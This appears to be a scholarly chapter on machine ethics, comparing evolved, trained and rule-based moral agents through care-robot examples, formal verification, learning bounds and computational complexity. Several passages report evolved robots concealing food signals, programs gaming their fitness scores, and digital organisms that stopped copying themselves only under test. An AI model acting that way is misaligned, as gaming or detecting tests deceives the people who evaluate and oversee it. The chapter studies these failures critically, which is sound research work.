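3. A machine can respond to moral reasons by deferring to people's moral judgement, but a machine that relies on deference is not responsible.
4. Designed machines are generally not autonomous either, although some special kinds of design may avoid this.
5. Humans became able to respond to moral reasons by evolving, and artificial agents might do the same while remaining autonomous.

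Suppose a care robot accepts a lucid patient's refusal because an ethics committee told it to. It does the right thing, but the committee did the moral thinking. On Gudmunsen's view, the decision would be more the robot's own if its ancestors had evolved a sensitivity to the reasons for accepting such a refusal.

Much depends on how far choosing a fitness function amounts to designing the agent's values. A designer who scores networks against nurses' verdicts has settled what the networks should value almost as firmly as one who writes rules. Gudmunsen's argument concerns artificial life, in which simulated organisms evolve in their own environment, so it gives little support to Howard and Muntean's plan, which starts with cases that people have labelled.

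If a designer specifies fewer of an agent's values, the agent has a better claim to values of its own, but there is less reason to expect that patients would like them. Gudmunsen sees unfamiliar values as part of the attraction, because a non-human moral agent could help people notice the biases of their own species. This is a good reason to study such agents, but a hospital would want to know a robot's values before letting it care for patients.

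### Robots that hide food

Selection for individual success can also lead agents to conceal information. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) simulated groups of ten robots in an arena three metres square. A food source and a poison source both glowed red, and robots could tell them apart only at very close range. A robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost a point for each unit near the poison. It could also emit a blue light visible to the others. In each generation, the best 20 per cent of 1,000 unrelated robots became parents.

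At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food and staying beside it, more of the light came from there, and the robots evolved to move towards the light. But only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that flashed beside the food attracted rivals that might push it away. The light carried the most information in generation 16, and much less by generation 46. From generation 53, robots were less likely to flash near food than near poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never flashed near food.

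The concealment was never complete, and 11.2 per cent of the robots still flashed more than half the time when near food. As the light became less informative, robots followed it less. Flashing near food then did less harm to the robot that flashed, so selection against it weakened.

The fitness function rewarded robots for finding food and avoiding poison, and did not score their use of light. Concealment evolved because it helped robots compete for a limited number of places. This is a weak form of deception, since the robots withheld a signal but had no beliefs about what others would think, but it can still have serious practical effects. If a hospital replaced the care robots with the most reported medication errors, selection would favour robots that reported fewer errors as well as those that made fewer.

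Evolution can also remove a useful behaviour that fitness no longer depends on. Floreano and Keller describe predator robots that evolved to be so good at chasing prey robots that they lost the ability to avoid walls, because they nearly always caught the prey before reaching one. A care robot might similarly lose the habit of checking for allergies if no patient in its training had any.

Joel Lehman and many other researchers collected similar surprises in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one case, an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to repair a program that sorted lists. The score depended only on whether the output was in order, so the evolved program returned an empty list. In another case, Charles Ofria tested digital organisms in a separate environment and removed any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved not to copy themselves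 when given the test's inputs, so they passed. An agent could pass a moral test in the same way if the test cases were easy to distinguish from real ones.

Lehman and colleagues argue that such surprises are common in digital evolution. Their collection doesn't show how common, because they invited researchers to submit surprising cases, which left out uneventful runs. It does show that the problem has arisen in many different systems. Networks trained by reinforcement learning can also learn unintended ways to raise their score. Qiu and colleagues' model learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols, and Alcaraz (2026) warns that an agent may learn to create the conditions that exempt it from a rule.

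### The Odyssey of the Fittest

*The Odyssey of the Fittest* (Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2025) tested whether agents trained to survive also behave ethically. The agents played a text adventure called the Odyssey, in which GPT-4o wrote each scenario and offered four actions. A separate instance of GPT-4o decided which actions the player would survive.

The evolved player was a Bayesian neural network, which draws its weights from a probability distribution each time it runs. It received a numerical summary of the current scenario and earlier ones, and estimated the chance of surviving each action. It played 500 easy, 500 medium and 500 hard scenarios, and after each stage NEAT evolved its structure and weights for 25 generations. The trained player then faced 300 test scenarios covering all levels of danger.

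The researchers compared it with a Bayesian network trained by stochastic variational inference (SVI), which adjusts the probability distribution over the weights to fit the data, and with GPT-4o itself. GPT-4o summarised its experiences in words, condensed the summaries into general principles, and received these principles during the test.

NEAT selected networks for how closely their estimates matched the survival labels in stored games, which differs slightly from the agents' goal of surviving. If an action was survivable, an estimate of 0.9 gave a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, while an estimate of 0.1 gave a loss of 2.30. A network that correctly predicted that all four actions were fatal would therefore have excellent fitness, even though its agent was about to die.

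The fitness function did not include ethics, so the network gained no fitness from choosing actions with higher ethical scores, although it received the scores of its earlier choices. GPT-4o produced these scores using the researchers' chart of values, which gave love 100, honesty 90, self-preservation 50, selfishness 20 and cruelty 0. In the revised version of the study, two of the four actions expressed values above 50 and two expressed values below 50.

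Waldner and Miikkulainen also meant ethics and survival to be unrelated, and in the first version of the study they told GPT-4o that there should be no correlation between them. The labels did not fully meet this aim. The table gives the average ethical score, out of 100, of the survivable and fatal choices. The two versions used different charts, so only scores from the same version are comparable.

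| Stage | First version, survivable | First version, fatal | Revised version, survivable | Revised version, fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78 | 65 | 49.8 | 41.3 |
| Medium | 74 | 75 | 51.5 | 41.7 |
| Hard | 63 | 79 | 50.0 | 49.4 |

In the first version, ethical choices were safer in the easy stage and more dangerous in the hard one. The instructions to GPT-4o may have caused this, because they said that ethical decisions were generally harder to reconcile with survival when danger was high. In the revised version, the difference was statistically significant only in the medium stage, where ethical choices were safer.

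The main results of the revised version are correlations between danger and what the players did in the test. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The p-value is the chance of finding a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship.

| Player | Danger and prediction loss | Danger and ethical score | p-value for ethical score |
|---|---|---|---|
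| NEAT | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.199 |
| SVI | 0.508 | 0.030 | 0.610 |
| GPT-4o | −0.597 | 0.117 | 0.049 |

Only GPT-4o's ethical scores changed significantly with danger, and the correlation was barely significant. Squaring it shows that danger accounted for about 1.4 per cent of the variation in those scores. Waldner and Miikkulainen's figures support neither their introduction's claim that the NEAT player became more ethical as danger rose nor its claim that the SVI player resorted to unethical behaviour.

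The first version had instead concluded that all three players became less ethical under danger. Its correlations were far stronger, at −0.738 for SVI and −0.883 for GPT-4o, but they were calculated from average scores at each danger level. Averaging hides the variation between individual choices, so a weak trend can look strong. The scenarios also differed. In the first version, the hard stage made unethical choices safer, so a player trying to survive had a reason to make them.

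The revised version also counts the players' choices by the value they expressed. Half the available actions expressed low values, so a player that ignored ethics would choose a low-value action about half the time. The NEAT player chose apathy, exploitation or cruelty in 147 of 300 cases (49 per cent), compared with 53 per cent for SVI and 46 per cent for GPT-4o. If those three labels cover all the low values, none of the players differed significantly from one that ignored ethics.

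In the first version, Waldner and Miikkulainen also tested whether the fitness of the evolved networks correlated with the average ethical score of their choices. The correlations after the three stages were −0.026, 0.026 and 0.031. None was significant, which again suggests that selection neither favoured nor penalised the ethical networks.

The evolved networks were not very good at predicting survival. In the first version, the NEAT player's average loss was between 2 and 8, and the SVI player's was between 1.3 and 1.8. If these are averages per action, as is usual, a player that always answered 0.5 would have had a loss of 0.69. GPT-4o did better, at 0.44 to 0.58, but it was predicting labels that another instance of GPT-4o had written. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a skilled survivor would behave when an unethical action was clearly the safest.

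The study supports the modest conclusion that evolution produced networks indifferent to ethics when ethics was left out of the fitness function. It gives no good evidence that pressure to survive makes agents less ethical, and it could not show whether evolution can make them more ethical, because NEAT never selected for ethics. Waldner and Miikkulainen leave that question to future experiments. A useful experiment would evolve some populations with ethics in the fitness function and some without, in the same scenarios, and have people judge the final choices. If GPT-4o supplied both the fitness scores and the final judgements, a network could do well on both just by learning GPT-4o's opinions.

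## Whether the machine's decisions can be checked and explained

A fitness function does not determine how an evolved robot will treat patients, so a hospital would want to check the finished robot before using it. Charisi and colleagues compare such checks with the certification of surgeons and machine tools, which people trust partly because someone has examined them against a standard. If the robot made a bad decision, the hospital would also want to know why. Symbolic methods have an advantage for both checking and explaining, but the advantage applies to less of the robot than one might expect.

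### Model checking

Formal verification is mathematical proof that every possible run of a system meets a stated requirement. One method deduces the requirement from a logical description of the system. Another, model checking, checks the requirement in every possible run of a model of the system. A successful check establishes M ⊨ φ, which means that the requirement φ is true of the model M. If a run breaks the requirement, the checker can show which one.

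*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* gives an example small enough to work through by hand. An unmanned aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Its ranked policy treats harm to people as the most serious concern, followed by harm to animals, damage to itself and damage to property. There are up to four places to land:

| Landing site | Concern at risk |
|---|---|
| Empty field | none |
| Empty public road | property |
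| Field with overhead power lines | property |
| Field with people in it | people |

Any combination of sites may be available, so there are 15 situations with at least one site. In eight of them, the aircraft lands in the empty field. In six, the empty field is unavailable, but the aircraft can use the road or the field with power lines. In the last, only the field with people is available. The requirement "land among people only if there is nowhere else" therefore holds in all 15 situations, so the engineers have proved it for this model.

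If the engineers also require the aircraft to prefer the road to the power lines, the policy fails that requirement in the two situations where both are available and the empty field is not. It counts both as damage to property, so it cannot choose between them. The engineers would have to add a finer distinction. In an earlier version of the scenario, Dennis and colleagues listed hitting objects on the ground as a separate concern. Only landing in the field with power lines risked this, so their agent chose the road.

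Each extra site roughly doubles the number of situations, and 20 sites would give more than a million. Charisi and colleagues think a full proof is unrealistic for an entire complex system, but that engineers can still prove things about its core parts.

### What researchers have proved

Dennis and colleagues used model checking on Ethan, their program for unmanned aircraft. In the scenario they verified, another aircraft approaches head-on. Ethan turns right, as the rules of the air require, but the intruder keeps coming. A planner then offers three more plans, where a higher rank again means a more serious concern:

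| Plan | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | turn-right rule (2) |
| Return to base | collision with an aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | 500-foot rule (2), objects on the ground (3), collision with an aircraft (4) |

During checking, each plan could succeed or fail, and the intruder could appear or vanish at any point. Dennis and colleagues proved four properties, one for each concern. Roughly, each property means that if Ethan's chosen plan puts that concern at risk, every plan Ethan has not yet tried risks something at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states of the model and took less than half a minute.

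The four properties can all hold even if Ethan picks a less ethical plan. When turning left fails, Ethan returns to base. If a programming mistake made it choose the emergency landing instead, all four properties would still hold, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can establish that Ethan always picks the most ethical plan, but somebody has to write them, and the checker cannot detect a missing one.

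The proofs also assume that the hand-written labels on the plans are correct, because the checker varied whether a plan worked but never whether its label was right. Dennis and colleagues further assumed that the designers know every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If two contexts overlapped, one policy might rank a concern that the other did not include, and Ethan could not compare them.

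Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the decision-making part of Winfield's rescue robot so that a model checker could examine it. They put the robot in a simulated grid of 25 squares with a hole in the centre. At each step, each of two people in the grid had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

The checker could not prove that nobody ever falls in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person. It did prove that if the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, she does not fall. A second program calculated that one person never fell into the hole, but the other fell in with a probability of about 72 per cent. The robot always started by moving to the far corner, the safe square nearest its own goal. From there the hole blocked its way to the second person, so she usually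 fell in even though the proven property held.

Dennis and colleagues also checked the decision-making part on its own, without the grid. They gave it four possible actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: the person falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the person has a collision, or the robot has a collision. In all 65,536 resulting cases, the program chose an action that left the person in the hole only if every other action did too. This is a strong result about the order of priorities, and it does not depend on how the world behaves. But the program simulates only one action ahead, so it can still choose a harmless move that leaves it with only bad options.

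Researchers have also applied formal verification to other kinds of agent. *Formal verification of moral values in MAS* starts with an ethical rule that ranks conflicting moral rules, then derives formal properties from it. Proving that an agent has these properties proves that it follows the ethical rule.

### Testing a network

A trained network contains no written rules to put into a model checker. According to Charisi and colleagues, model checking would first need a symbolic representation of what the network has learned. The practical alternative is to test the network on many situations, which engineers generate partly at random and steer towards parts of the problem that earlier tests have missed.

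Suppose a hospital tests a network on 300 refusals picked at random, and the network gets every one right. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The hospital can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. The calculation works for a network of any size, whether evolved or trained. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the hospital would need about 3 million cases, each with a reliable verdict.

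A low average error rate can also hide a serious fault. Suppose one refusal in 500 comes from a patient who doesn't speak the hospital's main language, and the robot gets all of these wrong. Its error rate is 0.2 per cent, and it has about a 55 per cent chance of passing the 300-case test without a mistake. The hospital could test the robot on these patients separately, but only if it suspected a problem. The test result is also reliable only if the robot behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Charles Ofria's digital organisms didn't, because they evolved to stop copying themselves in his test environment.

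### Bounds on moral error

In 2018, Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues, in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, asked how many training cases would guarantee a low rate of moral error before anyone tests the finished network. They treat moral behaviour as a function from situations to actions, and they take their answer from the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning:

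m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |H| − ln δ)

Here m is the number of training cases, ε is the highest error rate the designers will accept, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. H is the set of functions the network could compute, and |H| is the number of functions in it.

A function with an error rate above ε gets all m random cases right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The probability that at least one such function in H does so is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

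If each weight can take 256 values, a network with d weights has 256 to the power of d possible settings. For an error rate of 1 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives:

| Weights | Training cases |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 2,000 |
| 1,000 | about 555,000 |
| 7 billion | about 3.9 trillion |

Delphi learned from 1.7 million annotations, so no realistic data set would be large enough to give a large language model this guarantee. Shaw and colleagues point out that far fewer cases may be enough in practice, so the model may still have a low error rate. The hospital's 300-case test uses the same formula with |H| = 1, because by then there is only one network to judge. Testing a finished network therefore takes far fewer cases than guaranteeing in advance that training will succeed.

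The guarantee also depends on demanding assumptions. The network must be able to compute the correct moral function, and after training it must fit every training case. The training cases must be a random sample of the situations the robot will meet, and their labels must be right. Shaw and colleagues stress the choice of H, the set of functions the network can compute. The "no free lunch" theorem implies that, averaged over every conceivable function, no learning method does better than any other, so designers can expect a small error only if they already know roughly what form the right answer takes.

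Shaw and colleagues admit that meeting these conditions may be harder than writing the moral rules by hand, the task that learning was supposed to avoid. They suggest holding machines to the same standard as people, who don't have to be infallible either. They also propose letting groups of agents learn from one another until their morals converge. Connected agents are mathematically guaranteed to agree if they communicate enough, but that is no reason to think they will agree on something good. A group that starts with a shared prejudice can converge on it.

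### Proofs about networks, and looking inside them

Engineers can prove how a small network will behave. Network E, produced by one generation of evolution in the care robot example, calls a nurse when danger + confusion − 1.2 is above 0. Suppose confusion can take any value from 0 to 1, and the hospital requires a call whenever a patient with a confusion score of at least 0.3 refuses a heart drug. The lowest possible total is then 1 (danger) + 0.3 (confusion) − 1.2 = 0.1, so the network always calls in these cases. This proof covers infinitely many possible inputs, more than engineers could test one by one.

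Hidden units make this much harder. A common type of unit gives 0 when its total is negative and otherwise passes the total on, so each unit has two modes. Once the modes are fixed, the network is a simple sum, and a program can find its worst case. But 10 units have 1,024 combinations of modes, and 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A good program can rule out many combinations without examining them, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

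Stating the requirement exactly may be an even greater obstacle. Network E has an input for confusion, so "a confused patient" has an exact meaning. A language model's input would be a nurse's notes, and no formula picks out all the sentences that describe a confused patient. Even a program that could handle billions of weights would need a definition of which inputs the requirement covers.

Interpretability research tries to find out what the parts of a network compute. Guarini did this on a small scale by examining his network's 24 hidden units, and found that killing and self-defence moved a case in opposite directions. Shaw and colleagues suggest labelling each unit with the logical sentence that fits it best and having a program look for contradictions between the sentences. In 2018 they had not yet built this program, and they conceded that it could not keep up with every change in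 a very large network. It would also check only the labels, not the network itself. If a unit labelled "the patient is confused" also responds to patients who speak slowly, the labels may be consistent while the robot treats those patients wrongly.

Two networks with the same structure and weights compute the same function whether they were evolved or trained, so random mutations do not in themselves make a network harder to read. Network E was evolved and is easy to read because it has only three numbers. Qiu and colleagues' language models are hard to read because they have up to 8 billion weights, and they would have been just as large after reinforcement learning.

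The search method can still affect the kind of network produced. NEAT starts with small networks, which should make them easier to understand, but it can also build an irregular tangle of connections. Heesom-Green and colleagues found that their networks grew over the generations unless size was penalised. But they measured size, which is only a rough guide to how well a person could understand a network. A proper comparison would involve evolving some networks and training others, all of the same size and on the same moral cases, then asking people to study each network and predict its verdicts. Without such an experiment, there is little reason to treat evolved networks as a special case.

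### Explanations and rationalisations

Charisi and colleagues describe systems that give separate weights to a million features of a case. They conclude that any explanation people can follow must be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie", because it will mention only the few most important features.

An incomplete explanation can still be true, whereas a rationalisation gives a reason that sounds good but played no part in the decision. If a robot says it called a nurse because the patient was confused, it leaves out a great deal, but the explanation is true if the patient's confusion made the difference. To find out, an engineer can change "confused" to "lucid" and run the case again. If the robot no longer calls the nurse, the confusion mattered. If it still calls, the explanation may be a rationalisation. The robot may instead have had two reasons, either of which was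 enough, so the engineer should repeat the test with the other likely reasons removed as well.

HERA, a program that can apply several ethical theories to the same case, has a similar built-in test. It counts one fact as the cause of another if both hold and the second would not have held without the first. A program that reasons from ranked rules can also print the steps it took, and those steps are the actual reasons for its choice among the options as described.

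Howard and Muntean allow their machine to justify a decision by rationalising it after the event. This may be enough for a patient who wants to know whether the decision was defensible, but not for accident investigators, who need to know what to repair. Charisi and colleagues support fitting robots with an "ethical black box" that, like an aircraft's flight recorder, stores the internal states of the ethical reasoning in the moments before an accident. For a ranked policy, the record would show which concerns the robot had classed as at risk. For a neural network, it could contain every number and still not show investigators why the robot acted as it did. A language model can write out its reasoning before it acts, but the text helps investigators only as far as it reflects what actually led to the action.

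### Decision trees and changing norms

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, prefer decision trees to neural networks and genetic algorithms because trees are more transparent and predictable. A decision tree is a series of questions with a branch for each answer. For the care robot, the first question might be whether the patient has refused a heart drug and, if she has, the second might be whether she is confused. The robot would call a nurse only if both answers were "yes".

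In their example of poor transparency, a bank turns down a seemingly excellent loan application and nobody can find out why, even in principle. Perhaps the applicant's first name is common among people who don't repay. If the bank used a decision tree, an auditor could read it, find a question about first names and remove it.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* compares predictability in machines to *stare decisis*, the legal principle that binds judges to follow precedent whenever possible. People can plan their lives only if they know roughly how a court will decide, though engineers may find the principle strange. A patient should likewise be able to count on the robot to respect her refusal tomorrow if it respected the same refusal today.

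The argument is strongest when the tree is small. The two-question tree and network E give the same four verdicts, and both are easy to read. A full tree 20 questions deep has over a million endings, too many for anyone to review. Each decision would still follow a path of only 20 questions, which is an advantage over a large network. But the path doesn't explain the decision if its questions mean nothing to the reader, such as questions about the brightness of single pixels in a photograph.

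The writer Chris Santos-Lang took the opposite side. He argued that the norms of any age must be free to change, so machines should not be tied to present standards, including those of transparency and predictability. Shaw and colleagues similarly want a moral agent to be able to adopt new principles, and they think fixed values would take this ability away.

Norms change, and a machine that always followed precedent would preserve old injustices. This is a reason to make machines easy to change, but it doesn't favour networks. A network trained on verdicts from 2015 will keep applying that year's norms until someone retrains it. An ethics committee can amend a decision tree in an afternoon and see exactly what it has changed. Judges also publish their reasons when they overturn a precedent.

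Santos-Lang's argument is stronger for machines that keep learning while in use, because they can follow a change in norms that no committee has noticed, though they can also follow a change for the worse. Charisi and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversation. Microsoft released it in March 2016 and withdrew it 16 hours later, after users had taught it to make offensive statements. Predictable machines have a weakness too, because children who learn that driverless cars slow down for them might make a game of slowing them down.

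*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* outlines a compromise in which the machine would learn its users' values but store them as explicit rules. It would then check new rules against standard scenarios and flag any that conflicted with accepted ethics, so norms could change and still be checked. People would also have to revise the standard scenarios from time to time.

### What a proof leaves open

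A machine can be proved to follow its rules even if the rules are wrong. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes a smart home that was supposed to evacuate people from a fire at night. It applied the principle of double effect from Catholic theology, under which an action with good and bad effects is acceptable only if the good outweighs the bad and the bad is neither intended nor a means to the good.

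The designers gave the people's safety a value of 10 and gave having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. Turning on the lights and evacuating therefore had a total value of 9. But at night, people needed the lights on to see their way out. The lights were a slightly bad means to a good end, so the principle ruled out the evacuation.

The program had applied the principle correctly, so a proof that it always did so would have succeeded. The mistake was in how the designers had described the situation, and many people asked to approve the description would probably have missed it too. A daytime test would not have exposed the problem either, because the house does not need its lights by day. The designers could not agree on a solution. The paper now leans towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights, so that it would no longer count as a means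 to the evacuation.

A different requirement does expose the mistake, namely that the house must evacuate its occupants whenever there is a fire, day or night. The designers could write this requirement because everyone agrees about what a house should do in a fire, but people may not agree on what to require when a lucid patient refuses a heart drug.

Even the right requirement covers only what the machine believes, a limit that Dennis and colleagues acknowledged in their 2016 proof. A house may be proven to evacuate its occupants whenever it believes there is a fire, but if its smoke detector fails, it will give no warning of a real fire and still meet the requirement.

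## How much computation ethical decisions need

A machine with good rules and true beliefs may still take too long to work out what to do. If a care robot has five options at each step and plans ten steps ahead, it has 5¹⁰ possible sequences of actions, or about 9.8 million. Each further step multiplies that number by five. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need these times:

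| Steps | Sequences | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 million | 0.01 seconds |
| 20 | 95 trillion | about 26 hours |
| 30 | 9.3 × 10²⁰ | about 30,000 years |

If the computation needed for exact ethical reasoning usually grows like this, machines will have to approximate, and soft computing is designed for approximation. This is a more direct argument for soft computing than claims about virtue or moral cases.

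Computational complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. It counts a problem as tractable if some method solves every case of size n in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of n such as n² or n³. For problems in the class NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but may take far longer to find one. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for all. Nearly all computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and are probably harder than NP-complete ones. If a problem is undecidable, no program can solve every case, however long it runs.

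### Stenseke's analysis

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, applied this theory to machines based on consequences, duties and virtues. He analysed specific problems that arise under each moral theory, rather than ethics as a whole, and assumed that the problems were stated exactly. He then asked how long an ordinary computer would need to solve them exactly in the worst case. He worked out the results about combining actions himself and took most of the others from computer science.

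| Type of machine | Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Pick the best single action when the outcomes are known | proportional to the number of actions |
| | Pick the best combination of any number of actions | exponential |
| | Calculate exact probabilities in a network of causes | NP-hard |
| | Plan a fixed number of steps with incomplete information | PSPACE-complete |
| | Plan with incomplete information and no final step | undecidable |
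| Duty-based | Look up a stored rule for the situation | constant |
| | Test whether a formula is valid in basic modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility | PSPACE-complete |
| | Find stable strategies that give a group the highest joint payoff | NP-hard |
| Virtue-based | Fit a single threshold unit to consistent examples | polynomial |
| | Fit it as well as possible to inconsistent examples | NP-hard |

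The virtue-based entries cover only learning, because Stenseke thinks nobody can yet describe human flourishing, emotion and tradition precisely enough to analyse them. The last row is relevant to the lifeboat model because its examples may have been inconsistent if case 14 had a wrong label, as Howard and Muntean came to believe. Finding the weights that make the fewest errors on inconsistent examples is hard in general, even for a single unit.

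### The proof about combined actions

Stenseke makes the robot's task as easy as he can. The robot has n possible actions and may perform each one at most once. An "oracle" instantly gives it the value of any plan, so it never has to predict anything. But the value of a plan need not be the sum of the values of its actions. A sedative and a painkiller might each help a patient, for example, while the two together endanger her. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

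1. A plan includes or omits each of the n actions, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 plans with at least one action.
2. The values of the plans that the robot has checked tell it nothing about the others.
3. If it skips a plan, that plan may be the best one.
4. To be certain of finding the best plan, it must therefore ask the oracle about all of them.

With four actions there are 15 plans, or 64 if the order of the actions matters. With ten there are 1,023, or nearly 10 million if order matters. At a billion plans a second, 50 actions would take 13 days without considering order, and 60 would take about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for the same calculation, which is a slip.)

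The conclusion depends mainly on the second step. If the values had no pattern, someone would have to specify each one separately, and a list for 40 actions would have over a trillion entries. A real designer would write a short formula, which might allow shortcuts. If the values added up, for example, the robot could consider each action on its own and keep the beneficial ones. But a short description does not always make a problem easy. Many planning problems that can be stated in a few lines are PSPACE-complete.

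### Whether rules need less computation

Machine ethicists often assume that following rules takes less computation than predicting consequences. Stenseke reports some support for this from a 2020 analysis by Lindner and colleagues, which examined how hard it is to tell whether a given plan is permissible. If the rules forbid certain acts, a program can check each act in the plan once, so the time grows in proportion to the plan's length. The utilitarian test is PSPACE-complete, because the program has to determine whether any other plan would lead to a better result. Tests based on avoiding harm are co-NP-complete, so a program can quickly confirm a counterexample but may take a very long time to find one.

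However, *On the computational complexity of action evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005) put consequentialism and duty-based ethics in equivalent complexity classes. The two analyses can differ because each required its own definition of what it takes to satisfy a theory. Stenseke concludes that there is no straightforward answer to whether duty-based ethics is computationally simpler, and that in many cases it is not.

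How much computation the Golden Rule needs depends on how the rule is defined. In its simplest version, a robot checks each action against its own preferences. This is quick, but a judge who followed it would never send anyone to prison, because he would not want to go there himself. In a second version, the robot uses the preferences of everyone affected. With two actions, five preferences and 8 billion people, it needs 80 billion checks. These would take only 80 seconds at a billion a second, so the main obstacle is finding out what all those people prefer.

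A machine can look up a stored rule in almost no time, but someone first has to fill in the table of rules. If a care robot records 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient, a complete table has over a billion entries, one for each combination of answers. A few general rules can replace most of these entries, but the robot then has to work out how the rules apply, and people have to accept that the rules will sometimes fit a case badly.

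### From slow exact methods to soft computing

People also decide by approximation. In an experiment that Stenseke cites, Joshua Greene and colleagues had people judge moral cases while doing a second mental task. The task slowed their utilitarian judgements but not their other ones, which suggests that people make many moral judgements without much calculation. If people can act decently this way, a machine may not need exact methods either.

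A trained network is also fast. One with 1,000 weights does roughly 1,000 multiplications per case, however complicated the case is. But if some cases require an enormous amount of computation, a small network will still answer them quickly, and some of its answers will be wrong.

Some problems remain intractable even when a less than perfect answer is acceptable. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where unattended children may get into mischief. A hospital with more patients than robots has a similar problem. In the general version, called the restless bandit problem, dividing attention optimally is PSPACE-hard, even for someone who knows exactly how each child will behave. Telling whether the best achievable reward is above zero is equally hard. A method that guaranteed at least half of the best reward would settle this question, because half of a positive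 number is still positive. So no fast method can offer that guarantee unless the exact problem is easier than computer scientists believe.

Soft methods usually avoid this obstacle by offering no guarantees. They may work well on most wards on most nights, but the designers have to test whether they do.

### The difficulty of training

Soft methods also face hard problems before the robot makes its first decision. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that training can be NP-complete even for a network with two hidden units and one output unit. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) states the problem as deciding whether any weights would make the network classify every example in a given set correctly. Each unit outputs 0 or 1 depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. The problem can grow because the three-unit network can have any number of inputs.

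Tolerating errors does not necessarily make a neural network easier to train. *Reducing Neural Network Parameter Initialization Into an SMT Problem* (2020) cites a result by Judd that, for networks in general, getting even two thirds of the training examples right is NP-complete. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) shows that training can be as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Computer scientists believe this is harder than any NP-complete problem. But the 2021 proof uses a specially chosen pattern of connections, and in practice designers may not need the best possible weights.

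Evolving the structure does not avoid the difficulty. According to *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), finding the smallest number of hidden units is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, even with only one input. NEAT starts with small networks, but it is not guaranteed to find the smallest one that can perform the task.

Evolution is not guaranteed to find good weights quickly either. By the "no free lunch" theorem for search, evolution does no better than trying networks at random when its performance is averaged over every possible fitness function. Real fitness functions are usually easier to search, because networks with similar weights tend to behave alike and get similar scores. Evolution can use this pattern where it exists, but it still often fails, as it did in most of Nunley's runs.

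These are worst-case results, so they don't show that training will fail in practice, and networks often learn far better than theory can yet explain. Symbolic methods can also do better in practice than their worst cases suggest. Deciding whether a formula of propositional logic can be true was the first problem proved to be NP-complete, yet solvers such as Z3 handle many large formulas quickly. An argument for soft computing is therefore unfair if it judges symbolic methods by their worst cases and networks by their typical ones.

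### Keeping symbolic reasoning small

Designers can also restrict symbolic methods to problems they know are tractable. Some logics that represent agents bringing things about are undecidable, which is a concern for robots, like those of Bringsjord and colleagues, that must prove an action is permissible. But in 2013 Guido Governatori and colleagues built a deontic logic that a computer can apply in polynomial time. It can distinguish between what is allowed because no rule forbids it and what is allowed because a rule explicitly permits it, but it can attach obligations and permissions only to simple statements and their negations. "The robot must call a nurse" fits this form, though more complicated obligations may not.

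Another option is to limit how far the machine looks ahead. Winfield's rescue robot could compare the consequences of about 30 moves and choose one every half second because it looked only one move ahead. Looking two moves ahead would have required 900 simulations, and three would have required 27,000. A care robot with 30 possible actions could similarly consider only plans of one or two actions. If order doesn't matter, this leaves 465 plans instead of more than a billion.

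These limits can lead to morally worse decisions. The simulated rescue robot that Dennis and colleagues checked also looked only one action ahead, and it usually failed to save the second person. But its designers know exactly what it ignores, so they can look for situations where this will matter. With a trained network, designers have to run tests to find out which considerations it hasn't learned.

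### Paying once or paying every time

A network needs a lot of computation for training but little for each decision afterwards. Suppose training takes a trillion operations and each decision then takes 1,000. An exact program that checks every combination of 20 actions, at one operation per combination, needs about a million operations per decision. After about 950,000 decisions, the network has used less computation in total than the exact program. A hospital that makes 50,000 decisions a year would take 19 years to reach this point, but 1,000 such hospitals sharing the network would take about a week.

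With only 20 actions, the time the network saves hardly matters, because the exact program takes about a thousandth of a second. With 40 actions, the exact program takes 18 minutes, and the network saves at least as much time on its first decision as its training took. But at 18 minutes each, calculating the correct answers for a million training cases would take about 35 years on one computer, so the designers would probably use nurses' verdicts instead. The network would then learn to imitate the nurses quickly, which may be very useful, but it would not learn the best plan in each case.

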